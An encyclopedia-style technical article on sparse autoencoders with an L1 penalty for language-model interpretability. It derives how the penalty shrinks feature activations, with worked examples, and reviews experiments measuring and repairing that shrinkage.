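# Feature suppression and surplus features in sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty

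## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It represents the activity at each moment as a sum of items from a long learned list, and it is called sparse because each sum uses only a few of them. The first sparse autoencoders for language models got their sparsity from an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the summed strengths of all the items in use. The penalty keeps most items at zero on any given input, but it also distorts what the autoencoder learns, and researchers have proposed several replacements since 2024.

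### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers called its activations. In some layers, each number is the output of its own small nonlinear unit, called a neuron. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, and most of the theory below uses this geometric picture.

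Studying a model by looking at the text that makes each neuron fire works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

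*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored one explanation. Suppose that a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this is Arabic script", as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, if it tolerated some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five,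 spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Rarity matters because interference does harm only when features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which two on-or-off features are stored in a single number, the first minus the second. The number is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, both are present in one input in 400. A readout built from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are.

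Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. The design of sparse autoencoders nonetheless starts from this hypothesis.

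### The architecture, with one input worked through

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot list the features of a layer in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can, because its hidden layer is wider than its input. It has two parts:

encoder: f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

decoder: y = W_d f(x) + b_d

Here x is an activation vector from the language model and y is the autoencoder's attempt to reproduce it. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit that ideally corresponds to one feature. Each latent owns one column of the matrix W_d, a direction in the original activation space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The vectors b_e and b_d are learned offsets, or biases. Training minimises

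loss = ‖x − y‖² + c · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The penalty is a sum of the activations without absolute values, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The coefficient c sets the strength of the penalty.

In a small example, the input has two dimensions and the autoencoder has three latents. The decoder columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder rows are the same three vectors, every encoder bias is −0.2, and the decoder bias is zero. The input x = (2, 1) contains the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. Multiplying x by W_e gives 2, 1 and −2. Adding the biases gives 1.8, 0.8 and −2.2, and ReLU sets the last to 0. The decoder adds 1.8 times the first column to 0.8 times the second, so y = (1.8, 0.8). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With c = 0.4, the penalty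 is 0.4 × (1.8 + 0.8) = 1.04, so the total loss is 1.12.

With the encoder biases at zero, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be higher, at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training on this input therefore favors the autoencoder that falls short by 0.2 on both latents.

The same example shows how interference can hide a feature. An input with the first feature at strength 2 and the third at strength 1 is the vector (1.4, −0.8). The third latent then receives −0.2 before its bias and does not activate, even though its feature is present. An encoder row of (0, −1.25) would detect the feature, giving its exact strength of 1 before the bias. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the best direction for reconstructing it. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues learned separate encoder and decoder matrices, and they found that latents with similar decoder columns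 had encoder rows that pointed in less similar directions. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### Why L1 and not a count

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small. This number is called L0, and it is 2 in the example above. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, relies on how the loss changes when a parameter moves slightly. But lowering the second activation from 0.8 to 0.79 leaves L0 at 2. The slope of L0 is zero everywhere except at the jump where a latent switches on or off, so it gives training no usable signal. Searching through combinations of latents is also impractical, because finding the sparsest exact combination is an NP-hard problem, and no known algorithm for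 such problems stays fast as they grow.

The sum of activations has a slope. Every active latent feels the same push toward zero, of size c, whether its activation is 5 or 0.05. A penalty on squared activations would push less and less as an activation shrank, and would leave many small values where L1 leaves exact zeros. L1 is also convex: for a fixed dictionary, the problem of choosing the activations has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. (Training the encoder and the dictionary together loses that guarantee.)

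Statisticians had long used the same substitution in regression, under the name lasso, which *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) expands as "Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator". Interpretability researchers wanted the selection, but the penalty also caused shrinkage. The penalty had been used in earlier autoencoders too. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, credits the L1 formulation to work by Coates and Ng in 2011, when researchers trained such networks on images and found latents for things like edges.

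### Why the decoder columns have fixed length

The loss as written can be reduced without activating fewer latents, by lengthening the decoder columns and shrinking the activations to match. In the worked example, doubling the length of every decoder column and halving every activation gives activations of 0.9 and 0.4. The output is still (1.8, 0.8), but the penalty drops from 1.04 to 0.52. With a factor of a thousand instead of two, the penalty almost disappears while the same latents stay active, so it would no longer push the number of active latents down.

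The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1 throughout training, as Bricken and colleagues did. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative due to Conerly and colleagues, which lets the columns have any length but multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Doubling the column and halving the activation then leaves the penalty unchanged. Both methods prevent the autoencoder from lowering the penalty through such rescaling, but the penalty still depends on how strong a latent is as well as on whether it is on.

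### First uses on language models

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the directions used to generate synthetic data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues extended this work to two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They scored each latent by having a language model describe the text that activates it, then testing how well that description predicted the latent's activations on other text. The latents scored well above neurons and principal components in the early layers, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer.

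Bricken and colleagues followed a month later, training dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They had tried more sophisticated algorithms but settled on the plain autoencoder, partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features the language model itself cannot access. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% where the latent is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active, so weak activations were a much less reliable sign of Arabic script than strong ones. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three.

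### How researchers measure the result

Mean squared error is the gap between x and y, squared and averaged over the data. Some researchers, such as Wright and Sharkey, also divide it by the number of dimensions, but others, such as Cunningham and colleagues, do not. Values of c therefore can't be compared directly between papers that use different conventions.

L0, averaged over many inputs, measures sparsity. The autoencoders that Wright and Sharkey trained on Pythia-70M had 2,048 latents, of which roughly 13 to 80 were active on a typical token. A higher c lowers L0 but raises the error, so the two have to be considered together. When Cunningham and colleagues varied c, they found a smooth trade-off, so no setting stood out as the right one.

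Even a small squared error can harm the language model's predictions if it affects information the model uses. Researchers therefore replace the real activations with the reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They report the increase in loss or in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 25 corresponds roughly to a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted reconstructions in one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

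Another way to express the damage is to compare it with the damage from zeroing the layer's output. By this measure, the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and their largest recovered 94.5%. They think such percentages overstate the dictionaries' quality, because zeroing a layer is a very poor baseline.

However, the L1 penalty cannot be the only source of the gap. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That autoencoder had no L1 penalty and instead kept a fixed number of the largest activations on each input.

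None of these numbers measures whether a latent matches a real feature, because nobody has a list of a language model's real features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Much of the evidence about L1 therefore comes from toy data, where the experimenter chooses the feature directions in advance. To score a dictionary, the experimenter finds the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity to each known feature, then averages these similarities over all the features. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every feature, but it may also contain duplicates or columns that match no feature, because these don't change the score.

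This early work led to two criticisms of L1 autoencoders. The first is that active latents activate too weakly, and the weakest features may vanish altogether. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakened activation shrinkage. The second is that the dictionaries contain too many latents, with broad features split into narrower ones that partly replace them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to optimising for sparsity in general.

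## How the L1 penalty shrinks feature activations

In the worked example above, an autoencoder that fell short by 0.2 on both active latents had a lower loss than one that reconstructed its input perfectly. A short calculation gives the size of that shortfall and predicts which features lose the most.

### One feature

Suppose that an activation vector x contains a single feature at strength g, and that the dictionary has a column of length 1 pointing exactly along it. Only the latent's activation f remains to be chosen. The reconstruction lies on the same line as x, a distance g − f away, so if the squared error is averaged over the d dimensions, the loss is

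loss = (g − f)²/d + c·f

Raising f slightly increases the penalty at a rate of c, whatever the value of f. It also reduces the error term, at a rate of 2(g − f)/d, but this benefit fades as f approaches g. Just below g, a further increase gains almost nothing in accuracy and still costs c. The two rates balance at

f = g − cd/2

If g is smaller than cd/2, the formula gives a negative number, which ReLU cannot output, and the best activation is zero.

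Realistic values for a small language model are c = 0.002 and d = 512, which make the shortfall 0.512. A feature of strength 2 then gets an activation of 1.488. The loss is 0.00349, compared with 0.004 for an exact reconstruction. A feature of strength 0.4 gets an activation of zero, because the loss is 0.0003 if it is left out and 0.0008 if it is represented exactly.

The shortfall depends on how the loss is written. Without the division by d, the shortfall is c/2, so c = 0.4 gives the 0.2 in the earlier example. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate shrinkage with this form of the loss in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of their paper on gated autoencoders. In their example, a coefficient of 1 reduces a feature of strength 1 to 1/2.

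The formula makes two predictions. One is that every feature above the cutoff loses the same absolute amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength:

| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.088 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.488 | 26% |
| 10 | 9.488 | 5% |

The second prediction is that a feature's frequency does not affect how much its activation shrinks. If the feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, its average loss is p times the expression above. Since p multiplies both the error and the penalty, the best f is the same whether the feature appears in every second token or one in a million. Measurements on Pythia-70M agree with the prediction about strength but not with the one about frequency.

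Because the L1 penalty reduces each active latent by the same amount, it also penalises information spread over many directions. A vector of length 2 along one dictionary column keeps an activation of 1.488, a reduction of 0.512. If the same length is divided equally among 16 perpendicular columns, each receives only 0.5, so all 16 activations are zero. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, study a model that combines one stable cue, such as the word "wait" in reasoning text, with random variation over many other directions. They prove that, for a fixed penalty and a fixed total amount of variation, the share of the variation that survives falls exponentially with the number of directions. They also prove an analogous theorem for autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations, so this bias toward concentrated signals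 is not specific to L1.

### Several features at once

When several latents are active, their columns may overlap, and the error left by one affects the others. Let D be the matrix of active decoder columns, g the list of true strengths and f the list of activations. The leftover error x − y is D(g − f). At the minimum, slightly increasing any active latent would lower the reconstruction loss by as much as it raises the L1 penalty, so the dot product of each active column with the leftover error is cd/2. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) states the same condition for regression, where every active variable has an equally strong correlation with the residual.

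Writing G = DᵀD for the table of dot products between active columns, the condition becomes G(g − f) = (cd/2)·1, where 1 stands for a list of ones. Solving for the activations gives

f = g − (cd/2) G⁻¹1

The formula holds as long as every activation it produces is positive and no inactive latent would lower the loss if it became active. If the columns are perpendicular, G is the identity matrix and each latent's activation shrinks by cd/2, as before.

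If two latents have columns with a cosine similarity of 0.5, G has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Both activations shrink by the same amount s, where s + 0.5s = 0.512, so s = 0.341. Features of strengths 2 and 1 get activations of 1.659 and 0.659.

Each latent loses less than it would alone because half of its neighbor's shortfall lies along its own direction. Raising either activation therefore reduces the error from both shortfalls, so the best activation is higher for the same penalty. When columns point partly against each other, each latent loses more than it would alone. At a cosine of −0.5, each loses 1.024, because the two contributions partly cancel in the reconstruction while the penalty applies to both in full.

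With three latents, the penalty can even make one activation too strong. Suppose two columns are perpendicular and a third has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. If the true strengths are 2, 2 and 1, the activations are 1.269, 1.269 and 1.366. One unit of the third latent supplies 0.6 units along each of the other two directions, or 1.2 in total, for a penalty of one, so using it in place of part of both lowers the total penalty. The sum of the activations always falls, since G⁻¹ is positive definite, but an individual activation may rise. Shrinkage in the strict sense, an equal loss for every active latent, therefore occurs only when the columns are perpendicular or in a few symmetric arrangements like the pair above.

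### Soft-thresholding and the lasso

For perpendicular columns, the best activation of each latent is the dot product of its column with x, minus cd/2, or zero if the result is negative. This operation is called soft thresholding. Hard thresholding also sets small values to zero, but it leaves larger ones unchanged. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that an L1 penalty on non-negative activations leads to soft thresholding, while a penalty on the number of active latents leads to hard thresholding. Any sparsity requirement can therefore remove weak features, but it is the L1 penalty that subtracts a constant from strong ones.

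The same mathematics appears in the lasso, a regression method introduced in Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). Regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables. For a single token, the activation vector corresponds to the outcome, the decoder columns to the variables and the latents' activations to the penalised weights. Tibshirani noted that when the variables are perpendicular and have length 1, the lasso has exactly the form of the soft shrinkage that Donoho and Johnstone had proposed for wavelet coefficients, which describe signals such as sounds and images.

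Statisticians also had a remedy for this shrinkage, which is to use the lasso only to choose the variables and then refit them by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. In the example with two overlapping latents, refitting returns the exact strengths of 2 and 1.

In *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) proved that the refitted estimate converges at least as fast as the lasso and has a smaller bias. This holds even when the lasso misses some relevant variables, because those variables have small weights. In one set of simulations, they used 100 observations and 500 candidate variables, of which five mattered. Refitting made little difference when those five had very weak effects, but it clearly outperformed the lasso when their effects were moderate.

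Refitting cannot restore a variable that the lasso left out, and the omission can distort the others. Suppose the two overlapping features have strengths 2 and 0.3. The second falls below the shortfall of 0.341, so its latent stays off. A refit using only the first latent removes the shrinkage but overestimates the first feature's activation as 2.15, because half of the missing feature lies along the first latent's direction.

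*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, advises against tuning the penalty for the lasso and then reusing that value for the refit. A strong penalty hurts the lasso partly by shrinking its weights. Refitting would undo that shrinkage, so the best penalty for the two steps together may be different. The same caution applies to an autoencoder whose activations are corrected after training.

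Refitting the activations can also reveal shrinkage. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) kept the same features active in toy autoencoders and refitted their activations. The activations rose by 22.5% under L1 and hardly changed in an autoencoder that keeps the k largest activations and has no penalty.

### Regression dilution

Activations can be too low even without a penalty. In ordinary regression, random error in the measured input flattens the fitted line, which is called regression dilution. If a thermometer is noisy, for example, some of its high readings come from days that were not especially hot, so the best estimate of the true temperature on a day with a high reading is lower than the reading.

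An encoder can have the same problem. Other features interfere with its estimate of any particular one, so its reading is roughly the true strength plus noise. Suppose that the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the feature, and ignore ReLU for simplicity. To minimise squared error, the autoencoder should multiply its reading by

(average squared strength) / (average squared strength + average squared noise)

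A feature of strength 2 that occurs in 1% of inputs has an average squared strength of 0.04. If the average squared noise is 0.01, the best multiplier is 0.8, so the feature's typical activation is 1.6 instead of 2. If the feature occurs in 10% of inputs, the multiplier rises to 0.98. Regression dilution therefore depends on how often a feature occurs, unlike the shrinkage derived above. It also reduces the feature's strength by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed amount.

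Dropping the penalty and rescaling each latent by one constant factor largely removes the shrinkage but leaves the dilution, since 0.8 was already the factor that minimised the error.

A reconstruction that is shorter than its input is ambiguous evidence of shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect reconstruction must be shorter than its input on average if no overall rescaling could improve it. Its mean squared length equals that of the input minus the mean squared error. In the example with 1% frequency, the input's mean squared length is 0.04 and the error is 0.008, which leaves 0.032 for the reconstruction. An L1 penalty shortens the reconstruction further, but it accounts for only part of the gap in length.

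### Where the derivation stops holding

The formulas assume that the autoencoder finds the best activations separately for every input, but a real encoder applies the same weights and biases to all inputs in a single pass. If the decoder columns are perpendicular, such an encoder can still reproduce soft-thresholding exactly, with rows equal to the decoder columns and every bias set to −0.512.

Activations are harder to compute when latents overlap. The standard algorithm for the lasso starts with all activations at zero and improves them in repeated steps. *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes an "explaining-away" term in each step, which subtracts what other active latents already account for. Zhu and colleagues show that an ordinary encoder corresponds to the first step alone, where this term is still zero, and that its learned weights can partly compensate for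 this.

In the example with a cosine of 0.5 and strengths of 2 and 1, the dot products with x are 2.5 and 2. A single step with the decoder's own columns gives activations of 1.988 and 1.488, and further steps lower them to the optimum of 1.659 and 0.659. Different encoder rows can separate the two features, but the bias must still be a compromise between −0.341, the right value when both features are present, and −0.512, the right value when one appears alone. The best compromise depends on how often the features occur together, so this frequency can affect shrinkage.

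When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of encoder weights fully solves the problem. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single-pass encoder cannot match the best sparse code when inputs can contain two or more features, even where the exact strengths are recoverable in principle. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found in experiments on handwritten digits that shallow encoders implicitly rely on nearly perpendicular features and have trouble extracting correlated ones.

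Nearly parallel columns also make the best activations hard for a single layer to learn. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) traces this difficulty partly to the matrix G. When G's smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, a slight change in the input can greatly alter the best activations. For example, if two active columns have a cosine of 0.99, moving x by 0.01 in the direction that separates them changes each activation by 0.07.

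The derivation also assumes that the decoder columns already point in the right directions, but they are trained at the same time as the encoder, so shrunken activations distort the signal that trains them. For a related network that runs many lasso steps per input, *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) proves that a fixed L1 penalty brings the dictionary only to within some distance of the true one, and that this distance depends on the penalty. Lowering the penalty from one lasso step to the next removes this bias.

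Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore argue that correcting the activations afterwards may not be enough, because rescaling a latent does not change the direction of its decoder column. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the columns matter by replacing trained encoders with an algorithm that solves the lasso separately for each input. The algorithm did not close the gap in recovering the true features when it used the dictionaries the autoencoders had learned, but it recovered them almost perfectly with the true dictionary, even though it still had an L1 penalty. In those experiments, wrong directions did more damage than shrunken activations. The L1 penalty is not necessarily the cause of the wrong directions, since classical dictionary learning also failed when there were many features.

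## How much shrinkage occurs in trained autoencoders, and how far rescaling repairs it

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of each layer, using six passes over 100 million tokens of web text and a penalty coefficient of 0.002. With these values, the derivation above predicts that the activation of each active latent shrinks by 0.512.

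Wright and Sharkey had no known feature strengths to compare against, so they divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation vector and averaged this ratio over many tokens. The average was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

The last layer may differ because its activations are larger, so the same reduction is a smaller share of each activation. The average squared error in the last layer was seven times that in the first, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

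However, an imperfect reconstruction tends to be too short even without a penalty. In the regression dilution example, its typical length is 89% of the input's, about the same as in Wright and Sharkey's first layer.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem. They find the single factor that would reduce the squared error most if it multiplied every reconstruction. One divided by this factor is the relative reconstruction bias, γ, which they calculate as

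γ = (average of ‖y‖²) / (average of x · y)

In the dilution example no rescaling helps, so γ is 1. If the only feature has strength 2 and an activation of 1.488, γ is 0.744, and dividing the reconstruction by 0.744 restores its full length. Wright and Sharkey did not report γ, but their attempt to repair the autoencoders suggests how much of the missing length came from shrinkage.

### Rescaling a trained autoencoder

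To repair the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder after normal training and inserted a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder. A latent with activation f and scale factor s contributes s·f times its decoder column. They trained the scale factors to minimize reconstruction error, without the L1 penalty. In some versions they also retrained the decoder bias or the whole decoder. These versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, much faster than the original training.

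Freezing the encoder doesn't change which latents are active, because multiplying an activation of zero by a scale factor still gives zero. Wright and Sharkey also tried retraining the encoder, and the number of active latents rose drastically, even when they retrained only its biases. The L1 penalty had kept these biases low. Without it, activating another latent is not penalized and usually reduces the error slightly, so training activates more of them.

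The table shows the improvement, averaged over the six layers, for each version that kept the encoder frozen and for a control in which Wright and Sharkey continued the original training. The perplexity gap is the increase in the language model's perplexity when reconstructions replace its real activations.

| What they retrained | Cut in squared error | Cut in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the penalty (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
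| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The control rules out extra training as the source of the gains. Scale factors alone account for about two-thirds of the improvement. They leave the direction of every decoder column unchanged, so they should not affect what a latent means. Retraining the whole decoder changes the directions only slightly. The average cosine similarity between old and new columns was 0.983, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

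The results of retraining the whole decoder varied by layer:

| Layer | Active latents per token | Length ratio before | Length ratio after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
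| 6 | 81 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

These figures imply that the unmodified model had a perplexity of about 40 on the same text. The repaired autoencoders therefore still raised perplexity considerably, and most of the gap remained in every layer.

In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 13% too short before the repair and 6% too short afterwards. Once the scale factors and decoder have converged without a penalty, no overall rescaling can reduce the error further, so γ should be close to 1. The remaining 6% must then come mostly from other errors, such as features the encoder misses, as Wright and Sharkey also suggest. By this estimate, shrinkage caused a little over half of the original shortfall.

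The length ratio is also a poor guide to how much an autoencoder will benefit from the repair. In the last layer, the ratio was almost 1 before the repair, yet the repair reduced the squared error there by 12%, as much as in any other layer. The ratio is an average over all tokens and latents, so it can be close to 1 even if many individual latents are too weak.

A scale factor also cannot fully correct a shortfall that is the same at every strength. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on half of the tokens where it appears and strength 3 on the other half. With a shortfall of 0.512, its latent's activations are 0.488 and 2.488. The scale factor that minimises the squared error is 1.237, which gives 0.604 and 3.078. The error falls by 69%, but the weak activations are still 40% too low and the strong ones are now slightly too high. Adding 0.512 whenever the latent is active would correct this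 example exactly, but a constant would not be exact for latents with overlapping columns, because their shortfall depends on which other latents are active.

### Do strength and frequency matter as predicted?

Wright and Sharkey used the repair to test the formula for shrinkage. They measured how much retraining the decoder had strengthened each latent in layer 5, then compared that increase with the latent's average activation and how often it activated. They left out latents that almost never activated, which had barely changed.

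If the penalty has reduced an activation to f by subtracting 0.512, the right scale factor is 1 + 0.512/f. This is 1.34 when f is 1.488 and 1.05 when f is 9.488, so weaker latents should have larger scale factors. The measurements were consistent with this, with a correlation of −0.710 between the logarithm of strength and the scale factor.

The formula also predicts that activation should increase by the same absolute amount in weak and strong latents. The correlation between this increase and log strength was close to zero (−0.078). This is partly because frequent latents gained more than rare ones but tended to be weaker, which masked a positive relationship between strength and the increase. (The published correlations imply a correlation of about −0.58 between log strength and log frequency.) After adjusting for frequency, the correlation between strength and the absolute increase was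 0.378, so stronger latents gained somewhat more than the formula predicts.

Activation frequency mattered at least as much as strength, although it should have had no effect. Log frequency correlated with the scale factor at 0.786, or 0.652 after adjusting for strength, and with the absolute increase at 0.569, or 0.646 after the same adjustment. The latents that gained most from the repair were therefore weak ones that activated often.

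Regression dilution depends on frequency, but it is an unlikely explanation because it should persist after retraining without the penalty. For this reason, Wright and Sharkey had expected to find no relationship with frequency.

Part of the correlation could come from the repair itself. A latent that activates on one token in ten million provides only ten examples in 100 million tokens, so its scale factor may not have moved far from its starting value. Slow convergence would make rare latents appear less suppressed even if the penalty had affected all latents equally. Wright and Sharkey recommend longer training to study extremely rare latents.

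Interactions between latents could also produce a correlation between the shortfall and frequency. The prediction that frequency is irrelevant assumes that features barely interfere with each other, but frequent latents have more opportunities to be active together. As shown above, overlap with another active latent can make the shortfall smaller or larger, so the sign of the correlation would depend on which latents occur together.

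Frequent latents may also compensate for features the autoencoder has missed. As in the earlier example of refitting, a latent can rise above its true strength by representing part of a missing feature. A latent that is active on many tokens would co-occur with more of these missing features, so retraining would make it stronger and turn its decoder column toward them. Wright and Sharkey found that the columns of weak, frequent latents rotated most, which fits this account, although their experiment was not designed to test it.

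### Re-optimising the activations on each input

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, looked for shrinkage without training any new parameters. For each input, they recorded which latents the autoencoder activated. They then kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the strengths of only those latents to minimise the squared error for that input, without letting any become negative.

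Activations that a penalty has suppressed should rise on average when they are readjusted without it, whereas activations that are merely inaccurate should rise in some cases and fall in others. Gao and colleagues compared L1 autoencoders with TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations on each input and have no penalty. The L1 activations tended to rise, while the TopK activations changed less and showed no overall tendency to rise or fall.

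Re-optimising improved the reconstruction and the language model's predictions for both types of autoencoder. The evidence for shrinkage is that the L1 activations moved mainly upward. Lower error alone is not evidence of shrinkage, since any single-pass encoder will estimate some strengths badly.

The test finds the strengths that minimize squared error for each input, so no scale factor or added constant can produce a lower error with the same decoder and the same active latents. Even so, it closed only part of the gap between the L1 and TopK autoencoders. The rest must come from the dictionary or from the choice of active latents.

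Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment on a one-layer language model. They froze a trained L1 autoencoder and learned two corrections for each latent, a scale factor and a constant shift. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstructions only a little. A gated autoencoder of the same size, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, produced much better reconstructions. They concluded that it had also learned better encoder and decoder directions.

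Bal's refitting experiment of July 2026, mentioned earlier, repeated the test of Gao and colleagues on toy data. A small network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, dropping ten of them and representing the other 22 well. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the compressed vectors, then compared an L1 autoencoder with a TopK autoencoder that had about the same number of active latents, roughly four per input. The results on 5,000 new inputs were:

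| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active strengths | +22.5% | −0.05% |

The reductions in error will probably be smaller in a language model. Adjusting the strengths of four latents can fit much of an eight-dimensional vector, but in Pythia-70M a few dozen latents have to fit a vector with 512 dimensions.

Bal's results also show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well with a poor dictionary. Before the adjustment, the average squared error at these settings was 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the percentages in the table gives about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, so the L1 autoencoder would have the lower error, unlike in the experiments on language models. But on average its dictionary contained a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9) for only 77% of the 22 features, while the TopK dictionary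 contained one for all of them.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same distinction. It notes that correcting the strengths doesn't show whether the autoencoder has found the true dictionary, because correlated inputs and alternative dictionaries can still leave this ambiguous.

### Measurements on other models

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, measured γ in autoencoders trained on sixth-layer activations from two models that predict board game moves. The models have the same architecture, with eight layers and 512 dimensions. One learned from 16 million chess games between people, and the other from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The autoencoders had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

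With a standard L1 penalty, γ was around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so rescaling would need to lengthen the chess reconstructions by about 2% and the Othello reconstructions by about 25%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the models or the data, but they did not isolate the cause.

Their training loss may have contributed, because it used the length of the reconstruction error instead of its square. With perpendicular decoder columns, the best activation of each latent then falls short by c times the length of the entire remaining error, instead of by a fixed amount. An autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs more accurately will therefore shrink them less, even with the same penalty coefficient. This makes it risky to compare values of γ between studies that use different losses.

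Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same effect in larger models trained on ordinary text. For L1 autoencoders in their one-layer model, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty coefficient increased. The pattern was the same in Pythia-2.8B, which has 40 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M.

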